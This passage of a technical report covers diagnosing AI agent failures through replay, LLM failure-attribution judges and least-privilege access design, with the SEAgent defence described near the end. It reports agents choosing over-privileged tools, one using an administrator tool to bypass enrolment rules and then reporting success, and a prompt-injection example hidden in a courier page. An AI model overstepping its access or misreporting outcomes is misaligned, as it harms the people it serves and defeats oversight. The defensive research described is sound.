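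The crossed test also shows why the shop needs more than one repair. The agent can't find the Irish order in any of the four cells, so the customer still doesn't get her refund. Giving the agent access to the region fixes that. The marker protects customers if another permission is missing in future. The eight false statements that remained with the marker in place are model errors, because the response included a warning that records might be missing. Like a 403, the marker can reveal that hidden records exist, so the order system should send it only to callers that are allowed to know this.

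### Replays that mislead

**Changed data.** If a colleague has already refunded the Irish customer, a later replay may behave differently just because it finds the order closed. Responses from outside services can change too. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, the original run received a normal response from Wikipedia's API, but the replay received a 429 error for too many requests. Both runs failed, but for different reasons, which a pass-or-fail count would have missed.

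**Hidden model updates.** A provider may change a hosted model between the original run and the replay, or between two sets of replays. If the shop tests the original system on Monday and the new identity on Thursday, a model update on Wednesday could cause the entire difference in results. Alternating the two conditions run by run spreads the effect of an update across both.

A hosted model may answer the same request differently even if it hasn't been updated. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. An investigator therefore can't rely on reproducing a hosted model's run exactly.

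**Caches.** A cache stores recent results so that a system doesn't have to calculate them again. If the order system saves the empty list from the agent's restricted search and then returns it to the account with wider access, the investigator will wrongly rule out the identity layer. The reverse can also happen if an engineer's search puts the Irish order in the cache. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a related problem when they tried to restore a test database by copying its file. The running program kept using the old version in memory without raising an error, and they noticed only because they had compared the restored contents with the saved ones. An investigator should clear every cache between conditions and check that the restored data match the snapshot.

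Engineers often test with accounts that can read everything. With such an account, the refund agent would find the Irish order in every replay, and the team might close the case as a random model error. Before each set of replays, somebody should compare the test credential's scopes with those in the original record.

A snapshot can be incomplete even if its hash matches after it is restored. In another experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tool calls failed at random. They restored each state, confirmed that its hash matched, and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and when 20% failed, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. When they saved that position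 too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because the five copies of each state always agreed and were all wrong in the same way. The control therefore has to reproduce the original run, not just give consistent results. The omission did not change the final task result in any of the 24 states, but that program retried failed calls until they worked. Nobody has measured how much such an omission affects an agent run by a language model.

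### Evidence from counterfactual replay

In counterfactual replay, investigators restore an agent to an earlier point, change something and check whether the outcome improves. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis tested this method on tasks much like the refund agent's. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents used 15 tools to refund customers, cancel orders and correct stock records. Four small models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 62 failures that recurred reliably.

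For each failure, another model read the whole run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the state before that step and checked that every earlier tool response matched the original exactly. It then carried out the new action and let the original agent continue on its own, five times. A placebo did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

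The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, they would have credited those recoveries to the diagnosis.

The best of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, and the lowest scored 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. A single correct action can thus rescue many failed runs, but some contain several independent mistakes.

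One case shows how precise the change has to be. An agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven of the models replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

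Canale and Soulis stress that a repair can work without fixing the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong sum at step 40, a correction at either step can work. Their score accepts both, which is suitable for rescuing a run, but someone who wants to prevent the next failure should look for the earlier error.

The study is good evidence that replay can test a diagnosis, but only for mistakes by the agent. The simulated tools worked correctly, and the researchers checked that every task was solvable, so no failure came from a missing permission or a faulty API. It is also unclear how well the results apply to stronger agents. The most capable of the four small models failed reliably on only three of 70 tasks, and on those it succeeded in 60% to 80% of replays. Better agents may fail less predictably, which would make the number of repeats more important.

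Other studies support the need for a control. Luan and colleagues gave each of their 536 failed tasks up to three fresh attempts without guidance, and 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 originally successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once. In one rerun, the system passed by giving the accepted answer to a question about snow in Chicago, but it wrote that it had relied on general patterns because it still lacked the data, so the fault remained. A targeted change at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of the failures in a single attempt, nearly three times the share repaired by up to three fresh attempts. The change combined a choice of step with advice to the agent, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

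A replay can also be inconclusive. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned suspected causes into edited instructions and ran each edit three times. On three sets of research tasks, 15% to 35% of the suspected causes were confirmed, 14% to 24% proved wrong, and 29% to 67% remained inconclusive, mostly because the agent didn't carry out the edited instruction. The model was GPT-4o, which is weak by current standards, so the shares may be different with newer models.

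Some of the inconclusive cases pointed to a problem in another layer. The web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the end of a page and couldn't process PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, editing the instructions was enough to make three of the inconclusive cases succeed. An investigator who can't get the agent to carry out a change should therefore check its tools and permissions before rejecting her hypothesis.

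A replay's result counts as evidence only if the replay runs the changed system. Another method, *CausalFlow* (2026), replaces a step and reruns what follows if software can execute it. Otherwise, it predicts the result. Prediction uses fewer resources and is safer for actions such as payments, but it produces another hypothesis about the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reported how closely an unchanged replay matched the original run. Until researchers routinely report this, readers can't tell how much of a measured improvement came from the change and how much from an inaccurate replay.

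## Using language models to search long records

A replay can test a suspected cause, but investigators must first find one, and the record of a failure may be too long for a person to read. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in analysed more than 70,000 agent messages and files. Automated failure attribution uses a language model, called a judge, to read the record and name the component responsible and the step where the failure began.

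Researchers usually score judges on agent accuracy, the share of failures in which the judge names the responsible agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. Agent accuracy can overstate a judge's ability, because if one agent takes most of the turns, a judge that always blames that agent will often be right. This is one reason *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) omits the measure. The refund agent works alone, so agent accuracy would always be 100% and wouldn't help find the faulty layer.

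### Who&When and its successors

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the runs, and people built the systems behind the other 58 runs, which are much longer. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of searching a run:

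- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole run and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the run contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

The best method found the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. Reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent, and reading it step by step worked best for finding the step.

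Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of the same benchmark.

| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
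| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply samples of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 in the last column by a single run. Even the best judge missed the step in about half of the short runs and six in ten of the long ones.

Some of those misses may come from errors in the labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 long runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request with a 400 error. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute 4 of these 25 failures to the agent directing the others and 21 to some other agent. A judge that correctly traced them to the harness and the provider's filter would lose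 marks. The standard prompt also rules out that answer, since it instructs the judge to "decide one single agent" even if none made an obvious mistake.

Later benchmarks tried to make the labels more reliable. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes a run only if the injected error turned success into failure, so there is good evidence that the labelled step caused the failure.

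Errors that researchers inject into an agent's run can be easier to spot than errors that occur naturally. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without using any other step. It found the error in all 311 runs of one text-game agent, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of error, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A team choosing a judge for real incidents should therefore look at each candidate's score on natural errors.

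Bi and colleagues' own method, which turns a run into a graph of steps and checks them for ten kinds of failure, shows the same pattern. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, it found the exact step in 31% of 303 runs with injected faults, compared with 3% for the all-at-once method and 1% for the step-by-step method. On the natural failures in Who&When, it did no better than the step-by-step method. They attribute this partly to the labels, because Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while their method picks the one that best explains the outcome. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single mistake by looking for several linked errors in each run.

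### Continual Search

With a long record, a judge may settle on a plausible cause before it has read all the evidence. Raj and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, developed Continual Search to counter this. The judge receives the record as a set of files, with tools to read and search them, and works in four turns:

1. It makes a first diagnosis in the usual way.
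2. It rereads the run from the start, derives a second diagnosis independently, and keeps whichever has better evidence.
3. It receives a list of the files it hasn't opened and must read them all before answering.
4. It opens anything still unread and gives its final diagnosis.

In the last two turns, the judge may change its answer only to an earlier cause, and it must support the change with an exact quotation. This prevents the judge from switching to a late symptom, but also from correcting an answer that is already too early. The wording differs slightly for single-file records.

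To test whether any improvement came from the search or just from the extra turns, the researchers copied the session after the first diagnosis. The copy served as a passive control and received only the instruction "Reconsider and reverify your current answer" at every turn.

They also built a test set, MegaRCA-Mix, because existing records were short. It contains 50 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tasks from many other benchmarks. The median record is 286,000 tokens long, compared with 2,400 for the Who&When runs they used. Each record includes the agent's transcript and the run's configuration, logs, grading output and leftover files. People labelled the first consequential error in each run and its category. The categories cover faults in the model, the harness, the environment and the grader.

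The score on MegaRCA-Mix is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the judge's labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct label for the refund failure is "missing access" and the judge outputs "missing access" and "mistyped number". Its precision is ½, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.67. Some failures have more than one acceptable set of labels, so the score for each case uses the set that best matches the judge's output. The final score is the average over all 50 cases, so an F1 of 0.608 doesn't mean that 60.8% of the diagnoses were right.

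The table gives the results on all five benchmarks. The measures differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Benchmark (median tokens) | GPT-5.5: first answer | Passive | Continual Search | Opus 4.8: first answer | Passive | Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (286,000) | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL (100,000) | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
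| TELBench (39,000) | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx (7,200) | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When (2,400) | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

On MegaRCA-Mix, Continual Search raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608, a 29% relative gain, while the passive control barely changed it. The amount of evidence the judge read explains much of the difference. Opus opened about 70% of the available evidence in the first turn. By the fourth, it had opened 98.5% with Continual Search but only 76% under the passive control.

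GPT-5.5 improved even more, from 0.356 to 0.569, but it gained just as much from the passive control, so there is no evidence that the instruction to open unread files helped that judge on those records. The MegaRCA-Mix result also comes from one run of the judge on 50 failures. The researchers repeated the test only on TRAIL, where Continual Search beat the passive control with Opus in all four runs.

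On the short records, Continual Search made both judges' final answers less accurate than their first ones. The judges had usually read everything already, so the later turns gave them no new evidence and only pushed them to change their answers. Continual Search also did not improve results on the largest third of the MegaRCA-Mix records, which had a median size of 3.4 megabytes. A team should use Continual Search when the judge has left files unread, and check the result with particular care when the record is very large.

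Combining several readings was less effective. On TRAIL, a majority vote of four separate Opus readings scored 0.430, compared with 0.482 for a single reading, and cost nearly twice as much as Continual Search. A panel of four different models scored 0.431. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help either. With Continual Search, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498.

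A judge that hasn't read every relevant file can blame the wrong layer. In one case, a user asked an agent to schedule an event, email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend proposed another time. The agent waited for a reply, received none and stopped. After reading only the transcript, the judge blamed the agent for giving up after about three seconds. It then opened the configuration and the console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had never delivered a reply. The judge changed its diagnosis to a fault in the environment.

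Judges still miss many faults that lie outside the model. Raj and colleagues tested how often Opus recognised defects in the benchmark itself, such as a broken service or a grader that contradicted the instructions. Opus found 5% of them in its first answer. With Continual Search it found 50%, and every defect it reported was real. When a judge reports a fault outside the model, it is therefore worth following up at once, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that no such fault exists.

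### What models rely on when they name a step

Zheng and colleagues looked inside seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to find out whether a wrong answer means that the model lacks the information. They recorded the model's internal activations x at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

s(x) = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled failures, and the probe selects the step with the highest score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short runs, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of cases and the probe in 47.6%. The probes beat prompting for all seven models, on both short and long runs. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

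They then looked for the parts of the model involved. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier piece of text influences what the model writes next. The researchers call the heads that gave most of their attention to the faulty step locator heads, and those that contributed most to the step number the model wrote writer heads. The link between the two groups seemed weak, so the researchers took a vote among the locator heads and fed the winning step into the writer heads. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short runs to 30.2%, and the method beat ordinary prompting for every model tested.

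This is good evidence that a small model can process useful information and still leave it out of its stated answer. The size of the gap is less certain because the probe, unlike the prompted models, was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. It may partly have learned where Who&When's annotators tend to place errors. The experiment also doesn't show that large commercial models have the same gap, since the researchers could test those only by prompting.

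Xu and Gao's experiments give limited evidence about larger models. They removed the agent's written reasoning from the text-game runs but kept its actions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference for the two models tested this way, so these judges seem to use the reasoning's meaning rather than its exact wording. Relying on the agent's reasoning is a problem when the fault lies in another layer, which may never appear in that reasoning.

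A judge trained on labelled failures can learn a quirk of the data instead of how to recognise errors. In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the record of the agent's reasoning stopped at the injected error, because the software that continued the run did not record any more reasoning. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Training can still help if what the judge learns applies to other failures. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on replayed and injected failures, outperformed much larger models on Who&When.

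### Reasoning errors in cloud diagnosis

Engineers used language models to diagnose cloud outages before they applied them to agent failures, and the models make similar mistakes in both settings. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on faults in two cloud applications. Each model received alerts and could look up how the services depended on one another. It then proposed three possible causes, each with a location and a type of fault.

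The best model included the exact cause among its three proposals in only 36% of cases for the smaller application and 9% for the larger one. These models are weak by late 2026 standards, so the rates are probably out of date. The reasoning errors are more likely to recur, and Opus 4.8's first diagnosis of the unanswered email was wrong in a somewhat similar way.

The researchers listed 16 kinds of reasoning error and used GPT-5 to mark them in 3,073 runs. They measured how strongly each error predicted a wrong diagnosis with the risk difference:

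RD = P(correct | error present) − P(correct | error absent)

Four errors had a risk difference worse than −15 percentage points. The examples and safeguards below apply them to the refund agent.

| Reasoning error | How it might appear in the refund case | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on one explanation | The judge blames the model for the false denial and never looks at the token's scopes | Ask for several rival causes before any conclusion |
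| Repeating steps without progress | The judge searches the same log for the order number again and again | Limit repeated searches, then hand the case to a person |
| Choosing evidence arbitrarily | The judge seizes on one slow database call and ignores the empty list | Give it a fixed list of records to read |
| Failing to update | The judge keeps blaming a mistyped number after finding the right one in the tool call | Ask for the evidence against its diagnosis after each new record |

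A strong association doesn't prove that the reasoning error caused the wrong diagnosis, because a difficult case could produce both. Another error on the list, confused provenance, means blaming the component that shows a symptom instead of the one that caused it, such as blaming the model for the order system's empty list. This error did not predict wrong answers in this study, apparently because a run counted as correct if any of its three proposals was right, even if another contained the error.

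More data did not always help. Removing the alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnosis, because their number distracted the models from other links between components. Removing performance measurements or logs made the diagnosis worse. In TraceElephant, fuller records had helped judges find the faulty step, but the added data was the input each component received before it acted, not a large volume of alerts.

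### Faults that the transcript leaves out

A better judge or a longer search can't recover information that nobody recorded. Suppose the refund agent searches for the right order and receives an empty list. The account may lack access to Irish orders (A), or the database copy may be hours out of date (B). Both produce the same transcript T, and Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of the two causes:

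P(A | T) / P(B | T) = [P(T | A) / P(T | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Because the transcript is equally likely under either cause, the middle term is 1 and the odds don't change. If missing access is normally three times as common as an old copy, a judge can rate it three times as likely here, but it can't determine which one happened. The token's scopes and the age of the database copy would show which one did, but neither is in the transcript.

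The transcript may also contain a real mistake by the model that hides an earlier fault in a policy. *TRACE* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent must process an invoice for $45,000. Its instructions set the limit for the standard route at $50,000, but the company's official policy sets it at $25,000. The agent misroutes the invoice and ignores a field marking it for procurement review. A judge with only the transcript could reasonably blame the agent for ignoring the field, but it would need the official policy to find that the agent's instructions were out of date.

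A team should therefore give the judge the identity and policy records along with the transcript, and allow it to answer "not the model" or "cannot be determined". Even complete system logs may not show everything that happened in the model layer. Raj and colleagues point out that many commercial models don't reveal their full reasoning, so an error in that reasoning may become visible only when the agent acts on it.

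### When a diagnosis needs a test

A judge can save time even if it is often wrong. Suppose exactly one of four layers is at fault and each takes an hour to check. In random order, an engineer needs 2.5 hours on average to find it. If the judge's first choice is right 60% of the time and she checks that layer first, the average falls to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 hours

The wrong suggestions do little harm because she checks each one. If she followed the judge's suggestions without checking them, four in ten repairs would target the wrong layer.

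A model's diagnosis is therefore good enough for deciding which log to open or which replay to run first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also accepts tentative automated labels for sorting minor, temporary failures, but recommends that a person rule out faults in the test and its environment before signing any formal attribution. It warns that agreement among several automated readers does not make a diagnosis reliable, which is consistent with the poor results of Raj and colleagues' majority vote.

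The team needs a controlled test before it takes an expensive or hard-to-reverse step based on a diagnosis, such as widening an account's access, replacing the model or holding a vendor responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite an earlier study in which agents often failed to verify their work even in successful runs. If a judge finds that failure in an unsuccessful run, replaying the run with the missing check added would show whether it affected the outcome.

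*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a different check, which tests whether the error a judge identifies as the cause of a failure also appears in new tasks. If it does, developers have evidence of a weakness worth fixing, but they would still need to replay the original run to learn whether that weakness caused the failure.

As an alternative to testing every case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a judge whose accuracy researchers have measured on representative failures with causes confirmed by intervention. A company could build a set of such failures from its own closed incidents. The set would have to include identity and policy faults, because a judge tested only on agents' mistakes could score well without examining anything beyond the model.

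## Limiting each agent's access to what its task needs

The replays showed that most of the refund agent's false denials occurred because its account could not read Irish orders. Letting the account read every order in every country would be the quickest fix, but a stolen credential or a careless search could then expose every customer's data. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. The shop should therefore add permission to read Irish orders and remove the permissions the task doesn't use.

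### Missing and excess permissions

Let N be the set of permissions a task needs and G the set the agent holds. The two sets can differ in two ways:

missing = N \ G

excess = G \ N

A missing permission causes refusals and empty results, which users may mistake for poor reasoning. An excess permission has no visible effect until a model's mistake or a software fault causes the agent to use it, or a thief uses it. A team that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to grant missing permissions and accumulate excess ones.

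To handle order 70418, the refund agent needs to read one customer's orders and make one refund of €40. The table shows how the shop might change the agent's access.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account that the shop's stock agent also uses | An identity that only the refund agent uses |
| Customer | In the identity service's log, but the order system ignores it | In the token, and the order system checks it |
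| Readable orders | Every order from Spain and Portugal | This customer's orders from any country, including archived ones |
| Refunds | Any order, up to €200 each without approval | Order 70418 only, up to €40, to the card that paid for it |
| Lifetime of the credential | 90 days | Ten minutes for the search and five for the refund |
| Policy checks | One for each refund | One for each call, plus a limit on total refunds |

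The agent's access becomes wider in one respect, since it can now read an Irish order, and much narrower in the others.

### Building the new access

The first step is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. If the refund agent and the stock agent stop sharing an account, the order system's log will show which one made a call, and the shop can give each one different rights.

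The second step is to keep the customer's identity attached to the request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. It recommends giving agents separate credentials that are bound to the user or system operating them.

The order system then has to combine the agent's rights with the customer's. The agent's identity should determine which actions are possible, and the customer's identity should determine which orders they apply to. Under this rule, the agent can refund the customer's own order but not her neighbour's. If the system allowed only actions that both the agent and the customer may take, the agent could never issue a refund, because customers have no right to issue one.

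Third, the shop replaces the 90-day credential with short-lived tokens for single tasks. The identity service issues one token for searching the customer's orders. After the search finds order 70418, it issues another that permits only the refund for that order. Ordinary tokens work for anyone who has a copy, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The refund token expires after five minutes, and a thief who found it could use it only to send €40 to the customer's own card. The shop can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that requires the caller to prove it holds a matching private key, so a copied token isn't enough on its own.

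Short token lifetimes don't help if an attacker steals the key that signs the tokens, because the attacker can make a new token when the old one expires. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The identity provider therefore has to protect the signing key, while the shop still has to review the permissions it grants.

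In the last step, software outside the model decides whether each call may go ahead. Before the order system pays a refund, it sends the policy service details of the agent, customer, order and amount, and receives a decision to allow the refund, deny it or ask a person. The model can propose any refund but can't change the rule. The check has to happen at every call. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who has taken over one of its components uses those permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

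### What the official documents ask for

The five-country guidance is the most specific of the official documents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1 with the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Besides the measures above, it recommends:

- credentials issued only when an agent needs them for high-impact actions, and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call
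- a ban on agents changing their own privileges
- human approval for actions where mistakes are costly, such as deleting critical records, with the system's designers or operators deciding which actions those are

These recommendations are not legally binding. The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, advice many businesses already ignore. An agent that handles customers' addresses and payments doesn't clearly fit that description. The shop could come closer to following this advice by limiting the agent to small refunds and hiding data it doesn't need, but a strict reading might still rule out using the agent at all.

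NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles include minimal, temporary and revocable access, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and a record the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

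The principles are meant to inform demonstrations and, eventually, a detailed practice guide. In November, the project page from NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.) NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens are further along, and NIST (2026) published the final version on September 15.

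Booth and colleagues explain that the Model Context Protocol follows draft version 2.1 of the authorisation standard OAuth. OAuth lets the shop issue and check tokens, but it doesn't specify how narrow their scope should be. A token with the scope "read orders" can comply with the standard and still expose every order in the database. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request more specific permission, such as to refund €40 on order 70418.

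### Less damage and fewer places to look

Narrow access limits the harm an agent can do, whatever causes it to misbehave, as long as the system enforces the restrictions correctly. For example, the Replit agent could not have deleted the production database through an account with read-only access.

Narrow access should also make diagnosis faster, because an investigator can rule out systems that the agent had no permission to use. Suppose the refund agent's old credential worked on 12 systems, exactly one of them is at fault, and each takes an hour to check. If all n systems are equally likely to be the source, the average search takes

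(n + 1) / 2 hours

That is 6.5 hours for 12 systems and 2 hours for three. However, the new design adds a token service and a policy service, which can also fail, so the investigator has five systems to check and needs 3 hours on average. The saving also depends on an accurate record of the agent's permissions at the time, since she can't rule out a system without knowing whether the agent had access to it.

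This second benefit is supported by reasoning rather than measurement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an agent acts under a trusted identity with too many privileges, its logs look legitimate and detection is delayed, but they give no figures for how much limiting access would help. Studies of agent privileges have measured which tools agents choose and how many attacks a defence blocks, but not how long investigators take to find the cause of a failure. Researchers could test the claim by planting the same faults in two copies of a system, one with broad access and one with narrow access, and timing how long engineers take to find them.

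### Agents that choose more access than they need

An agent may hold several permissions that are each enough for its task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pick the least powerful one. They built 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. For each task, the agent had six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed the more powerful tools.

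Let p(t) be the privilege level of a tool t, and U the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing a tool h is over-privileged if

there is a tool t in U with p(t) < p(h)

Each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the agent's first call and worked on the second. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. Each agent had five turns. The researchers counted a violation if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. The overall rates below come from their results for each type of risk.

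| Model | Tasks with over-privileged tool use |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Ordinary tool failures caused most of GPT-5.2's violations. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 of the 544 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. In an example with a smaller model, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a 503 error, meaning the service was temporarily unavailable, and a request to try again. The agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, then reported success.

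The test may exaggerate how readily agents overstep. Agents had access to all six tools, and the instructions allowed them to try others after a failure without mentioning privileges. An agent that used the administrator's tool was therefore careless but didn't break a rule. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026, and the low rates for the strongest of them suggest that newer models may do better. But even a rate of 2.6% matters for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day, because temporary errors are common.

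Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool reduced the problem, but less so after a tool had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made one small model much more likely to refuse them, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues also trained models to retry and to prefer lower privileges, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks with little loss of general ability. Removing the administrator's tool is more reliable than any of these methods, because an agent can't misuse a tool that its credentials don't cover.

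### How SEAgent enforces rules outside the model

Some tasks need powerful tools, so a deployment also needs rules about when an agent may use them. In January 2026, Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to enforce such rules. It uses mandatory access control, which means the rules are set centrally and the programs they apply to can't override them.

Before a task begins, people and a language model label each tool by whether it works on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph with a point for each user, agent, tool and database and an arrow for each transfer of information. When the agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. The first policy that matches determines whether SEAgent blocks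 the call, allows it or asks the user. If none matches, SEAgent allows the call.

One of its policies looks for this path:

tool A → any steps → tool B

SEAgent blocks a tool call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if an earlier tool returned unfiltered information from outside. For example, the refund agent might read a courier's tracking page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to refund a different order. The page is external and unfiltered, and a refund is a sensitive write, so SEAgent blocks the refund even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

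The table compares SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool separately. The attack figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and the rest come from ordinary tasks.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| False alarms, one tool | n/a | 5.3% | 0% |
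| False alarms, two tools | n/a | 18.3% | 0% |
| False alarms, three or more tools | n/a | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Time per task, three or more tools | 15.5 s | 64.4 s | 12.8 s |

SEAgent also blocked every attack in a second benchmark. One type, instructions planted in a database, had succeeded against the unprotected agent in 50% to 80% of cases. For confused deputies, the evidence is a single worked example in which a web-search agent tells another agent to unlock a front door. Ji and colleagues wrote the policies with these kinds of attack in mind, so the 0% attack success rate is good evidence that the policies work as intended but weaker evidence that they would stop attacks nobody has thought of.

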